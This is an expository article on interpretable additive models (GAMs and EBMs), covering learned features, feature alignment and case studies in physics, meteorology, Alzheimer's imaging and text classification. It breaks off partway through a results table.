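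In the fitted model, a positive accumulated position raised the output target and a negative one lowered it. Lowering the target makes sense if the farm is holding back power on purpose, because it continues that strategy. But the position may also be negative because there was less wind than forecast. The model would then lower the target further, whether or not the grid had a surplus, because a single curve gives the same contribution whatever made the position negative.

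Bruninx and colleagues replaced the curve with a surface that also depends on the estimated forecast error, so that the accumulated position matters only when the farm is actually holding back. They made other changes after consulting experts, and the revised model explained 57% of the variation in the network's decisions, down from 61%. In their simulation, the costs of deviating from the schedule rose from €0.36 to €0.63 per megawatt and period, compared with €3.22 without any control. The revised model kept most of the savings, but costs rose more than one would expect from the small drop in fit.

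The asthma effect has a similar cause, because the asthma variable reflects both the disease and the prompt care that usually comes with it. But in this case, the hospital data had no second variable that could have separated the two.

### Questions that a list of contributions doesn't answer

A patient may want to know more than what each input added, such as which facts were enough to settle a decision. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies how much computation answering such questions takes for GAMs without interactions.

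Suppose a hospital admits patients with a score of at least 0, and the intercept is −0.5. For one patient, age contributes +2, fever +1.5 and blood pressure +0.5. The lowest values on the three curves are −1, −0.5 and −0.5. If all three contributions took their lowest values, the score would be −2.5. Fixing the patient's age raises this worst case by 3, to +0.5, so age alone guarantees admission. Fixing only the fever raises it by 2, to −0.5, which isn't enough.

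The same procedure finds the smallest sufficient set of inputs in any GAM. The program calculates how far each contribution could fall, then fixes inputs, starting with the one that has the largest possible fall, until changing the rest can't alter the decision. This takes little time if each input has a limited list of values, as in an EBM, because the program can read the lowest point of each curve from a table. Bassan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, finding the smallest set is intractable in the worst case when neural networks produce the curves and inputs can take any value. A neural network's curve may be too complicated to search efficiently for its lowest point.

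Some questions are hard to answer even with short tables. To find out whether an input could ever change a yes-or-no decision, a program may have to check whether some combination of the other inputs brings the score close enough to the cut-off, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. SHAP values for the score are easy to calculate if the inputs are independent, because each one is the input's centred contribution. SHAP values for the decision are intractable in general, though rounding the contributions can make them manageable when the inputs have few possible values.

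Bassan and colleagues leave models with pairwise surfaces to future work, so their efficient methods don't yet cover a typical EBM. Correlated inputs are another limitation, because the guarantee that age is sufficient covers every combination of the other inputs, including impossible ones, such as a body mass index that does not match the patient's height and weight. Two models with the same predictions can also differ in which inputs are sufficient. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, x₁ alone determines the decision in the model 2x₁, but it may not in the model x₁ + x₂.

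### What the contributions still establish

Despite these problems, the contributions still describe the model correctly. If a hospital uses the model 5x₁ − 3x₂, a higher x₂ lowers a patient's score if x₁ stays the same. An auditor needs to know this, because the hospital may admit a patient whose x₁ and x₂ differ, or begin to measure x₂ with a new device. The model will then score patients by this formula, even if another model fits the old data equally well. But the negative contribution describes only how the model uses x₂, so it isn't evidence that x₂ protects patients.

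Unrestricted models have the same ambiguity, since a random forest can also rely on either of two correlated inputs. In a GAM the choice is at least visible in the curves, and a modeller can refit the model with different random starts or another program and compare them.

The combined contribution of overlapping inputs is more stable than their separate contributions. When x₁ and x₂ are equal, for example, their combined contribution is 2x₁ in all three models. It therefore makes sense to read overlapping inputs, such as the four counts of hospital stays, as one reason, although a doctor can no longer tell from the total which input to act on.

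Zhang and colleagues think a single model with unique curves may be enough when its purpose is to make predictable decisions. They recommend giving experts several models of similar accuracy when the purpose is to learn about the world from the curves. The experts can use what they know about causes to choose between the models, or look for data in which the overlapping inputs vary separately.

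## What does additivity still guarantee when the features are learned?

When an encoder supplies the inputs, a GA2M still adds up curves and surfaces, but it applies them to numbers that the encoder has calculated from the raw data x:

score(x) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(zⱼ(x)) + Σ fⱼₖ(zⱼ(x), zₖ(x))

Here x might be a photograph or a doctor's note, and zⱼ(x) is the learned feature in position j. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) similarly divides interpretable networks into three parts. A backbone turns the input into a hidden representation, a second part turns that into concepts meant for people, and a third combines the concepts into a prediction. In the formula above, the encoder corresponds to the first two parts and the GA2M to the third. Most of the networks Barbiero reviews use a linear model for the third part, with neural additive models among the exceptions.

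### What carries over

The contributions still add up exactly to the score. Two photographs with the same value of feature 217 receive the same contribution from its curve, and a reader can look up what any other value would have contributed. An EBM also limits how much each term can contribute. If the curve for feature 217 runs from −0.20 to +0.35, no photograph can gain more than 0.35 from it, even one very unlike the training photographs, because the software gives values beyond the last bin the same contribution as the last bin.

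However, the model no longer has to be additive in x. In the earlier example of two drugs that are dangerous only together, no GAM of the two drugs could represent the danger. But an encoder can output z = x_A × x_B, which is 1 only for patients who take both, and a GAM with one straight line for z then represents the danger perfectly. This GAM has no interactions between its features, yet adding drug B raises the score by 1 for patients on drug A and leaves it unchanged for other patients.

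What-if questions also become harder to ask. A doctor can imagine the same patient with a temperature of 39 °C instead of 41.5 °C. But changing feature 217 requires changing the photograph, which may alter all 500 features at once. The curve gives the effect of raising feature 217 while the other features stay the same, but there may be no photograph with that combination of values.

### One feature can contain the whole model

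If the encoder can compute any function, the additive form excludes no model. If F(x) is any unrestricted model, such as a large neural network that estimates the risk of death from an X-ray, the encoder can output F(x) as its first feature. When the first curve is a straight line with a slope of 1 and all the other terms are zero, the GAM makes the same predictions as F.

Ordinary neural networks are already additive in their learned features. Rügamer (2023) points out in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* that the last layer of a deep network multiplies learned features by weights and adds up the results. Such a network is a GAM in those features, with straight lines for curves. Additivity in learned features is therefore not enough to make a model interpretable, because most of the networks that people call black boxes have it.

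Additivity does restrict the model if the encoder is limited. For example, when the modeller freezes an encoder trained for another purpose, the GA2M can combine its features only one or two at a time, so it may be less accurate than a network that combines them freely.

Another useful limit is to give each feature only part of the data. Suppose some features come from a patient's X-ray, the others come from the doctor's notes, and no surface combines the two kinds. Adding up the terms within each group gives

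score = b₀ + A(X-ray) + B(notes)

This is a GAM with two inputs and an unrestricted function of each. A reader can see that the X-ray added 0.8 to the score, which is informative even if none of the features learned from the X-ray has a meaning. As with measured variables, the figure depends on where the modeller sets zero, and concurvity can make it uncertain how much each input contributed.

The division fails completely if a network also receives information that belongs to another term. *deepregression* (2021), which describes software for combining regression terms with neural networks, illustrates this with 1,000 artificial cases in which y = 2x plus noise. The model has a linear term for x and a network that also receives x. It fits the data equally well whether the linear term contributes 2x and the network nothing, or the linear term contributes 0.5x and the network 1.5x. Any other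 split that adds up to 2x would fit just as well.

*Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) solves this by removing from the network's features everything that a linear function of the measured variables could reproduce. Training usually processes cases in small batches, and Rügamer shows that applying this correction to a batch with fewer cases than measured variables removes the network's whole contribution. With the 46 inputs of the pneumonia model and batches of 32 patients, the network would contribute nothing.

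Rügamer therefore trains the model without the restriction and corrects it afterwards. In the example with 0.5x and 1.5x, the correction computes the slope of the network's output in x, which is 1.5, and moves it to the line, restoring the coefficient of 2. The predictions stay the same, as they do in purification. But the correction gives a definite meaning only to the terms for measured variables. Rügamer notes that the network's own part is hardly ever unique.

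### A trained encoder can redraw the curves

Suppose a feature z runs from 0 to 1, and both extremes are dangerous. Its curve is f(z) = 4(z − 0.5)², which contributes 1 at either extreme and 0 at the midpoint. If the encoder and the curves train together, the encoder can output z′ = 4(z − 0.5)² instead of z, and the curve for z′ is then a straight line. Every case receives the same contribution as before, but the plot now shows risk rising steadily, and cases from the two dangerous extremes lie at the same point on the axis.

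The encoder can also stretch an axis without merging any cases. If it outputs z³ instead of z, a curve that first takes the cube root leaves every contribution unchanged. A gentle slope can still become a steep one. The curve's height for a given photograph remains the amount that the term adds to that photograph's score, but its shape between photographs depends on how the encoder spaces them. The axis for age can't be stretched like this because the length of a year is fixed.

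The encoder has less freedom if the feature also appears in a surface. The surface may have to take different values at the two extremes that z′ merges, so the encoder may be limited to stretching the axis unless it supplies a second feature for the surface to use.

Freezing the encoder keeps the curves from shifting as it trains, but the spacing of its outputs is still arbitrary. That spacing barely affects an EBM, because its bins and trees depend only on the order of the values. An EBM fitted to z and another fitted to z³ should give each case nearly the same contribution, even though their plots look quite different.

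Modellers can also remove most of this freedom by allowing only straight-line effects. In *Integrating Neural Encoders in Bayesian Generalized Linear Mixed Models for Multimodal Data* (2026), a network learns one feature, which the model multiplies by a coefficient. Doubling the feature and halving the coefficient changes no prediction, so the feature's scale is still arbitrary. The researchers therefore gave the learned feature and the true one the same mean and spread before comparing them. In three simulations, their correlation was at least 0.997. But the researchers had generated the data from a single hidden quantity with a straight-line effect. If the true effect were U-shaped, a straight-line term would push the network to output a U-shaped function of the hidden quantity instead of the quantity itself.

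### The same score along different axes

Straight lines bring a problem of their own when there are several features. Suppose the score is 3z₁ + z₂, and define two new features, u₁ = z₁ + z₂ and u₂ = z₁ − z₂. Then

3z₁ + z₂ = 2u₁ + u₂

for every case, and an encoder that can output z₁ and z₂ can just as easily output u₁ and u₂. Now take a case with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, for which u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 2:

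| Features | First contribution | Second contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| u₁ and u₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The contributions are exact in both versions. In the first, one feature raises the score and the other lowers it. In the second, one feature contributes nothing and the other accounts for the whole score.

Unlike concurvity, this ambiguity does not require correlated inputs. If z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so are u₁ and u₂, and the penalty that Siems and colleagues designed to separate contributions does not favor either pair.

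Curved terms make the axes less arbitrary. The term z₁² equals (u₁ + u₂)²/4, which contains the product u₁u₂, and a GAM of u₁ and u₂ can't represent that product. A GA2M can, using the surface for that pair, so adding surfaces restores some of the freedom to mix features. Mixing z₁ with z₂ becomes impossible again if z₁ also has a surface with a third feature, because the rewritten model would generally need a term with three inputs.

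The axes of real networks are not completely arbitrary. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, review several studies of image classifiers. One found recognisable properties both along single features and along random mixtures of them. Another found that features became harder to interpret when the axes were rotated, which suggests that training gives the original axes some special status. A third found that each concept was spread over several features and that each feature contributed to several concepts. Using a network's own features is therefore probably better than using random mixtures, but it doesn't guarantee that a feature corresponds to one concept.

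In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) conclude from earlier theoretical work that training for accuracy alone cannot guarantee interpretable features. If an encoder is flexible enough, uninterpretable features can achieve the same accuracy as interpretable ones on training and test data. Some methods also favor features that are rarely active or uncorrelated with each other, but Marconato and colleagues consider the connection between these properties and interpretability unclear.

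### Editing, retraining and new data

A modeller can still set a learned feature's curve to zero or redraw it, and this directly changes the model that makes the predictions. This is an advantage over editing a simplified explanation of a neural network. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) doubt that there is a general way to translate such an edit back into the network. But the modeller also needs to know what the edited term stands for.

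In an invented example, an encoder reads doctors' notes. Asthma lowers the score by 0.5 because patients with asthma get better treatment, and wheezing raises it by 1. The encoder's first feature is the sum of the two conditions (asthma + wheezing), with a weight of 0.25, and its second is their difference (asthma − wheezing), with a weight of −0.75. The doctors want to remove the effect of asthma without changing the effect of wheezing.

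| Edit | Effect of asthma | Effect of wheezing |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | +1.00 |
| Set the first term to zero | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Set the second term to zero | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Change the weights to 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 | +1.00 |

Setting either term to zero changes the effects of both conditions. The correct edit changes both weights, and the doctors could find it only if they knew how the encoder had mixed the two conditions. They might not notice the problem, since neither term is labelled "asthma".

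Further training can also undo an edit. If the modeller sets one term to zero and keeps training the encoder, the encoder can move the same information into another feature. If the modeller redraws a curve as a steadily rising line, the encoder can respace its outputs along that line until every case has its old contribution back. The old predictions still fit the training data, so training favours restoring them. With measured variables, deleting asthma and retraining let the wheezing term take over part of its effect. An encoder can also learn a new feature that detects asthma, so the modeller has to freeze the encoder before making any edits.

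Replacing the encoder creates more work. When a hospital retrains a model of clinical variables, doctors can compare the new age curve with the old one, but the old curve for feature 217 may not apply to a new encoder's feature 217. The modeller can look for matches by running both encoders on the same images and comparing their outputs. If the new features mix the old ones, however, they may not match one-to-one, in which case the doctors' approvals and corrections do not carry over.

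A learned feature can also change its meaning while the encoder stays the same. Marconato and colleagues discuss artificial images of simple white shapes on a black background. If every shape in the training images is in the centre, an encoder may appear to have separate features for shape and size. When the shapes move towards the edges, these features may start to vary with position as well, which is one cause of what researchers call leakage. The GA2M would still compute contributions from the same curves, although their axes no longer measure the same things. A feature without a name can't be checked against a second instrument, as a faulty thermometer can.

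### Conditions for a meaningful feature

These difficulties would mostly disappear if a learned feature had a meaning independent of the model. Researchers have proposed several conditions for this, but none is generally accepted. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still calls the formal conditions for interpretability an open question.

Weld and Bansal informally define a model as intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing a feature will change the output, and can reliably modify that response. They consider GA2Ms suitable for problems with a moderate number of semantic features, meaning ones that people understand. Too many features may overwhelm users, and users who don't understand what the terms mean cannot ask useful what-if questions.

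Limiting the number of features does not prevent a single feature from containing a whole network, because a model with one feature meets any such limit. Requiring features to be semantic may not prevent it either, since any doctor understands the phrase "predicted risk of death". That requirement should exclude stretched and mixed features, but Weld and Bansal offer no test of whether a learned number is semantic. They describe one method that trains an image classifier together with a program that writes captions, so that the hidden features may come to match words, but some of the resulting explanations mention details that are not in the image.

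*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal condition. In its example, a model predicts whether the digit in an image is even. A user can run the model and translate its prediction into words, or translate the input into words, such as "this is a zero", and work out the answer without the model. The model is interpretable for that user if both routes always lead to the same answer.

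Checking this for every possible image is not feasible, since even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues prove that the check becomes manageable if there are fewer features than raw inputs and the features keep the information that matters for the outcome. Once the features are known, the rest of the image must also add nothing to the prediction. Finally, each feature must have a translation, which is a human term that applies to the same objects.

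A feature that contains the whole model can meet all of these conditions. For example, an unrestricted network could output a single feature, "even". If the network is accurate, this feature keeps all the relevant information and applies to the same images as the word. The user can follow the step from the feature to the identical prediction, but learns nothing about how the network recognised the digit. The conditions therefore need a further rule that features must not simply restate the outcome.

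They work better against redrawn curves and mixed axes. A yes-or-no concept has only two values, so its term has two contributions and no curve for the encoder to redraw. This protection weakens if the model uses the concept's predicted probability, such as 0.9, because the encoder can stretch a probability scale like any other. The condition on translation excludes most mixtures. In the doctors' notes example, the sum of asthma and wheezing equals 1 for patients with either condition alone, and no ordinary medical term covers that group.

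Several translations may work equally well, which Barbiero and colleagues identify as another gap. A model can label zeros as ones and ones as zeros and still predict correctly which digits are even, if its last step reverses the labels too. Data on the outcome alone cannot reveal the swap. The modeller has to establish the right names by training the features on labelled concepts or by testing the finished features against labelled examples.

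Marconato and colleagues base their condition, which they call alignment, on this matching of names. They imagine a person with a set of knobs, each of which changes one property of the scene, such as an object's colour or size. The person turns one knob at a time and watches the features. If only one feature responds to the colour knob, and it responds in a way the person can follow, the person can call that feature "colour". Alignment has two requirements:

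- Each feature depends on only one property, and stays the same when someone forcibly changes the others.
- As that property increases, the feature on average always rises or always falls.

The first requirement excludes a feature that contains the whole model, such as a general risk score, because it would respond to several properties unless the outcome depended on only one. The second requirement prevents an encoder from turning a U-shaped curve into a straight line, because its feature would have to fall and then rise as the property increased. The encoder can still stretch parts of the feature's scale, so a reader of an aligned feature can trust that the risk first falls and then rises, but not how steep the curve looks or where its lowest point appears. If enough cases have labels for the property itself, the modeller can correct this by plotting the contributions against the labels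 instead of the feature.

The first requirement also excludes mixed axes, but only after someone has chosen the properties. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are the logarithms of a rectangular shape's width and height, relative to a typical shape. Their sum u₁ is then the logarithm of its relative area, and their difference u₂ measures how elongated it is. A shape with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1 is about 2.7 times as wide as the typical shape and 0.37 times as tall. The model's score of 2 for this shape can be split into 3 from width and −1 from height, or into 0 from area and 2 from elongation. People understand all four properties and can vary the two in either pair independently. Marconato and colleagues accept this consequence because they regard interpretability as relative to a particular person's concepts, and a doctor and a patient may need different ones.

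They also define a weaker version, in which a group of features corresponds to a group of related properties. Features may mix within the group as long as the mixing loses no information and people can understand it. Width and height could form such a group. Their combined contribution is 2 in either description, and a GA2M could show the group as one heat map. A group that combined the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would be much harder to understand.

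Testing alignment is difficult outside artificial images. A program that draws shapes can change a shape's size without changing its colour, but nobody can change a patient's kidney function in a real scan and hold everything else constant. Marconato and colleagues say that no existing measure of alignment suits properties that influence one another, as many medical properties do.

The tests also need labels, preferably from the people who will use the model. If the features are already aligned with a person's yes-or-no concepts, changing each concept once is enough to find the matching feature. If they are scrambled, Marconato and colleagues estimate that the matching could take up to 2ⁿ labelled examples for n concepts. With 20 concepts, aligned features need 20 changes, while scrambled features could need up to 1,048,576 examples. To reduce the labelling, they suggest training on general-purpose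 labels first and then adjusting the features with a few labels from the user. How to estimate alignment without a full set of labels remains an open problem.

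## What happened when image and text features were used?

An EBM needs a table of numbers, so using one on images means first deciding what each number will measure. Several groups of physicists and meteorologists wrote formulas for visible properties, such as the depth of a stripe or the texture of a cloud. A Dutch medical group used neural networks to produce the numbers. For text, researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley used a language model to score separate phrases, which people can still read.

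### Dark stripes in clouds of cold atoms

*Extending Explainable Boosting Machines to Scientific Image Data* (Schug, Yerramreddy and colleagues, 2023) uses images of Bose–Einstein condensates, which are clouds of atoms so cold that they behave like a single wave. Some of these clouds contain a soliton, a disturbance that keeps its shape as it travels and appears as a dark stripe. The model had to sort 3,091 images, each with one stripe, into three classes. There were 2,229 ordinary solitons, 796 partial solitons, which lie in one half of the cloud, and 66 vortices, in which the atoms circulate and the stripe is lopsided.

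The soliton study described each image with a Gabor wavelet, a small patch of parallel waves that fades towards its edges. A program tries different widths, heights and wavelengths, keeps the wavelet that responds most strongly to the image, and finds the point of strongest response, which should lie on the soliton. It then measures the response in the four quarters around that point. The EBM receives these four strengths and the point's two coordinates. Unlike an encoder's outputs, these six numbers come from a rule that training on the soliton types doesn't change.

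Schug and colleagues also had a second set of numbers, from fitting an upside-down Mexican hat curve (a dip between two shoulders) to the density of the atoms.

| Model | Accuracy | Vortices found |
|---|---|---|
| EBM, Gabor features | 84.8% | 1.5% |
| EBM, fitted curve | 87.4% | 1.8% |
| EBM, both | 91.4% | 31.8% |
| EBM, both, with ratios of quarters | 92.8% | 44.5% |
| Best neural network | 91.9% | 96.6% |

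Labeling every stripe an ordinary soliton would already give an accuracy of 72.1%. The best EBM and the best network were equally accurate, but the EBM found about 29 of the 66 vortices and the network found about 64. The network also produced more false positives: 62% of the images it labeled as vortices were vortices, compared with 87.5% for the EBM.

The researchers added the ratios in the fourth row as features after the EBM's terms for vortices showed that the quarters mattered in combination. Each ratio divides the response in one quarter by the response in a neighbouring quarter. A stronger response at the bottom right than at the bottom left, for example, indicated a vortex, which fits the lopsided shape.

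Vertical position was one of the most important features for partial solitons. Schug and colleagues consider this intuitive because partial solitons occur in the upper half of the cloud, but in this data set they do so only because the researchers had flipped every image in which the soliton was in the lower half. The feature's contribution is correct for the prepared images, but a physicist who didn't know about the flipping could draw a false conclusion about condensates.

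Spielman and Zwolak (2026), in *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*, classified the same three types using 14 numbers from the Mexican-hat fit, which they now applied separately to the top and bottom of each cloud. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of each type that a model identifies correctly, so rare vortices count as much as ordinary solitons. The EBM reached 92.2%, and the better of two neural networks reached 87.0%.

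They take this as evidence that a readable model can beat an unreadable one, but the comparison favoured the EBM. An earlier program had assigned the soliton types from the parameters of this same kind of fit, so the EBM started from numbers closely related to those that had determined the answers, while the networks had to work from pixels. The test set also contained only 13 vortices, so misclassifying one more would have lowered the EBM's balanced accuracy by 2.6 points. Adding altered copies of vortex images raised that accuracy to 94.3%, but it also raised the number of vortices in the test set to 27, so the test set probably contained altered copies too.

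The EBM's curves are easy to compare with physics. The curve for the position of the dip in the lower half is almost flat, as it should be if a soliton's type depends on its shape and not its position. Spielman and Zwolak attribute this clarity to the inputs, writing that an EBM's explanations are "only as meaningful as the tabular representation provided to the model". They consider principal components, a standard way of compressing images into a few numbers, unsuitable as inputs because a single component can mix the shape of the cloud with interference from the laser.

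### Two descriptions of the same measurement

Readers can learn different things from two tables made from the same images, even when the tables give nearly the same accuracy. In *Automation of quantum dot measurement analysis via explainable machine learning*, Schug, Kovach and colleagues (2024) studied quantum dots, tiny islands of electrons that may one day store information in quantum computers. To set up such a device, physicists vary the voltages on two of its gates and plot the current as an image. A triangular region of current between two bright walls means the electrons flow where they should. Of the study's 902 images, 210 showed such a triangle.

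The first description used Gabor wavelets of three sizes in two diagonal directions, plus the estimated positions of edges. The second imitated each image with a simple artificial one made of three smooth steps, one for each wall and one for the diagonal side of the triangle. Each step has the form

m / (1 + e^(r(x − b)))

where m is its height, r its steepness and b its position. A program adjusts the steps until the artificial image resembles the real one, then passes 12 numbers to the EBM. Nine are the heights, steepnesses and positions, and the others are the angle of the diagonal, the amount of blur used in the comparison, and the mismatch that remains.

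The EBM classified 92.5% of the images correctly with the wavelets and 90.5% with the fitted steps, each with an uncertainty of about one percentage point. Labeling every image bad would have given an accuracy of 76.7%. Adding the most useful wavelet to the fitted steps brought the accuracy to 91.7%.

From a wavelet's high contribution, a physicist can infer that the image contains a diagonal pattern, but not how to adjust the device. The position of the diagonal side, however, can be converted into volts. For one image, Schug and colleagues used the fitted shape to suggest a working point of about 0.09 volts on both gates. They call the explanations from the fitted steps "qualitatively superior". This is plausible, but it is their own judgement rather than the result of a test with other physicists.

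Even in this table, the most important feature was the mismatch between the real image and the artificial one, which is not a property of the device. Images with a moderate mismatch were more likely to be good. Schug and colleagues explain that a bad image with only two walls is easy to imitate, so its mismatch is small, while a very large mismatch usually means poor data. A reader can follow this only after learning how the fitting program works.

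The fit also discards information that the EBM needed. In one image, part of the triangle carried no current, which made the measurement bad, but the model classified it as good. Three steps can't represent a hole in the triangle, and the curves don't show that such holes exist.

### Storm clouds and edited curves

Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, based their features on how an expert would recognise an overshooting top, a dome of cloud that a strong updraught pushes above the flat top of a thunderstorm. Such domes often accompany hail and tornadoes. They look bright and bubbly and are colder than the cloud around them, so the researchers calculated average brightness, texture and infrared temperature for each two-kilometre-wide pixel.

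For texture, they used the contrast between neighbouring points in a small tile of the visible image:

contrast = Σ p(i, j)(i − j)²

Here i and j are grey levels from 0 to 255, and p(i, j) is the share of pairs of neighbouring pixels with those two levels. A uniform tile has a contrast of 0. If half of the pairs differ by 10 levels and the rest are equal, the contrast is 50. The researchers then took the logarithm of the contrast, rescaled the result, and set it to zero wherever the temperature was above 250 kelvin (−23 °C), because overshooting tops are colder than that.

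With three features, the EBM has only three curves and three surfaces. The researchers examined all six and changed two of the curves. The brightness curve had a spike at low values, which they traced to small low clouds and dark areas outside the storm tops, so they flattened it. They also stretched the texture curve and moved it down, so that weak texture counted against an overshooting top and strong texture counted more strongly for one.

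Nobody had labelled the overshooting tops, so the researchers trained the model on radar-based labels for convection, the rising air in a storm. Every overshooting top lies within convection, but most convection has no overshooting top. The researchers therefore chose features and edited the model in the hope of turning a detector of convection into a detector of overshooting tops.

The model was trained on the summers of 2021 and 2022 and tested on that of 2024, with these results for about 10.7 million pixels:

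| | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 14,959 | 30,755 |
| False alarms | 13,891 | 32,424 |
| Missed pixels | 198,196 | 182,400 |
| Precision (share of detections that were correct) | 0.519 | 0.487 |
| Recall (share of labelled pixels found) | 0.070 | 0.144 |

These figures measure agreement with the convection labels, so even a perfect detector of overshooting tops would have low recall. They cannot establish that the edits worked, partly because lowering the detection threshold would also have increased recall, probably while reducing precision. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence about overshooting tops comes from three scenes that they selected and judged by eye, and they recommend labelling the tops by hand before drawing firmer conclusions.

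One scene shows why a reader needs the surfaces as well as the curves. Its overshooting tops were mostly in shadow, and the edited brightness curve lowers the score of dark pixels. The model found the tops anyway because the surface for brightness and temperature gives high scores to pixels that are both dark and cold. The surface for texture and temperature was much less informative, and the researchers could only suggest that it corrects the curves. Texture is set to zero wherever the cloud is warm, so the effects of the two inputs are hard to separate.

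In another scene, the model mistakenly marked cold, U-shaped areas around the tops. These areas are also bright and textured, so their brightness, texture and temperature values are similar to those of the tops. The researchers could see from the curves that weakening the effect of texture or temperature would also have lost real tops, so no single curve was at fault. They suggest adding the height of the tropopause, the top of the weather layer, as a feature. The texture feature caused another error, which shows that even a feature with a fixed formula can respond to more than its name suggests. Its formula responds to any sharp border between light and dark, not only to bubbly cloud.

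### Alzheimer's disease: eleven predictions in one table

Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An Interpretable Machine Learning Model with Deep Learning-based Imaging Biomarkers*, replaced formulas with trained networks. They used brain scans from 855 people in an American-led research programme, 335 with Alzheimer's disease and 520 controls. From each scan they computed a three-dimensional map of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies.

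They set aside 10% of the people for testing and built the model from the rest in four steps:

1. They trained a network to predict Alzheimer's disease from the whole brain.
2. They covered one small block of the map at a time and recorded how much the network's prediction changed. Adding up these changes over many people showed which places mattered most to the network.
3. They chose the ten most influential patches, each a cube of 30 by 30 by 30 points, and trained a smaller network on each one to predict the disease from that patch alone.
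4. They gave the eleven predicted probabilities to an EBM, which learned eleven curves and two surfaces.

The researchers chose the patches using maps from cross-validation within the 90% of people outside the test set. Using the test set to choose them would have made the results look too good. They divided the 90% into five groups, trained a network on four and made maps for the fifth, and repeated this for each group. They collected the eleven probabilities in the same way, so the EBM did not learn from predictions that a network had made about its own training cases.

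For comparison, they trained a second EBM on the grey-matter volumes of 11 brain regions, chosen from 75 because they differed most clearly between patients and controls. They also tested the whole-brain network alone. All three models classified 336 people from Dutch university hospitals: 198 with Alzheimer's disease and 138 with subjective cognitive decline, meaning they reported worsening memory or thinking.

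| | AUC, held-out 10% | AUC, Dutch hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| EBM with eleven network outputs | 0.970 | 0.887 |
| EBM with eleven regional volumes | 0.899 | 0.853 |
| Whole-brain network alone | 0.944 | 0.852 |

The held-out 10% is about 86 people, roughly 34 of them with the disease. With so few, an AUC of 0.970 has a standard error of about 0.02, nearly as large as the EBM's lead over the whole-brain network. Kang and colleagues report that lead as statistically significant, but their confidence intervals come from only ten resamplings of the test set. The advantage over the volumes is larger and therefore more convincing.

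The Dutch data are a better test because they come from other hospitals and include more people. The EBM's AUC on these data is 0.035 higher than the network's. But when the researchers trained the whole-brain network on all 855 people instead of 90% of them, its AUC on the Dutch data was 0.872, which would reduce the EBM's lead to 0.015. This network's accuracy was 78.9%, against 77.8% for the EBM.

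Any advantage over a single network may also come from combining eleven of them, as Kang and colleagues suggest. They also tested a plain average of the eleven outputs, but reported the result only in a supplement. Comparing the EBM with that average would show how much its curves and surfaces add to accuracy.

### Which region counted, but not what was there

Each input to this EBM is the probability of Alzheimer's disease predicted by one network. The input has a name, a fixed scale and a clear definition, so it meets some of the conditions for readability, but it is already a prediction of the diagnosis that the EBM is supposed to explain. If a patch has a predicted probability of 0.9 and contributes +0.8, a doctor learns that the network scored the patch as typical of the disease, but not whether the score was due to lost tissue, an unusual shape or a fault in the scan.

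A rising curve for the predicted probability of disease is no evidence that the network learned something sensible, because a higher probability should usually raise the score whatever the network has learned. The curve for the volume of a brain region is more useful, because a radiologist can measure the volume again and expects Alzheimer's disease to shrink certain regions. However, the model with the more readable inputs was less accurate in this study.

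Kang and colleagues call their model more interpretable than a black box because it gives the importance of every input. This is somewhat useful for the ten patches, because each local network takes only its own patch as input, so its contribution cannot come from anywhere else in the brain. Doctors could therefore notice if the model relied heavily on a region that the disease normally spares.

The importance of a region is still uncertain. Some of the patches overlap, and all eleven networks predict the same diagnosis, so their outputs are probably strongly correlated. As with the four counts of hospital stays, the EBM can divide the credit among them in several ways. The whole-brain network is also a complete, unrestricted model whose input includes every patch, so its term can include evidence from any of them. A low contribution from a patch therefore doesn't mean that the patch had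 little influence on the diagnosis.

### Adding up phrases

Text can be divided into pieces that people understand without help from the model. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022) used this in Aug-GAM (formerly Emb-GAM), which they describe in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*. Aug-GAM keeps phrases as the inputs and uses a language model only to work out how much each phrase should contribute.

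The usual additive model of text counts phrases and learns a separate coefficient for each. Two-word phrases keep some of the word order that single-word counts lose, since "drug caused" and "infection caused" are separate inputs. But most long phrases occur rarely. A collection of 2,313 sentences from financial news contained 39,597 different three-word phrases, 91% of which occurred only once. A model can't learn a reliable coefficient from one occurrence, and it learns nothing about phrases missing from the training texts.

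Aug-GAM passes each phrase separately through BERT, an older language model that turns text into a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. It adds up the embeddings of all the phrases in a text and fits one weight to each of the 768 positions. If φ(phrase) is the embedding and w the list of weights, the model is

score = b₀ + w · φ(phrase 1) + w · φ(phrase 2) + …

where the dot means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the products. Each phrase therefore contributes a single number, and these numbers add up exactly to the score. Similar phrases tend to have similar embeddings, so what the model learns from "very poor" also affects "really poor", even if the second phrase never occurred in training.

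Nobody can interpret the embedding's 768 positions individually, but a reader needs only the total contribution of each phrase. Mixing the embedding's axes would change what each position contributes but not that total.

Aug-GAM must pass phrases through BERT one at a time for each phrase to have the same contribution wherever it appears. BERT normally reads a whole text at once and adjusts each word's embedding to the words around it. The embedding of "good" could then contain information about "not" several words earlier, and its contribution would depend on the rest of the text. Because each phrase's contribution is fixed in Aug-GAM, the software can store all the contributions in a dictionary. After training, it needs BERT only if the user wants a value for a new phrase.

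Singh and colleagues tested the method on financial news, two sets of film reviews and a set of tweets sorted by emotion:

| Accuracy | Financial news | Rotten Tomatoes reviews | SST2 reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coefficient for each phrase | 85.0% | 75.0% | 82.8% | 89.0% |
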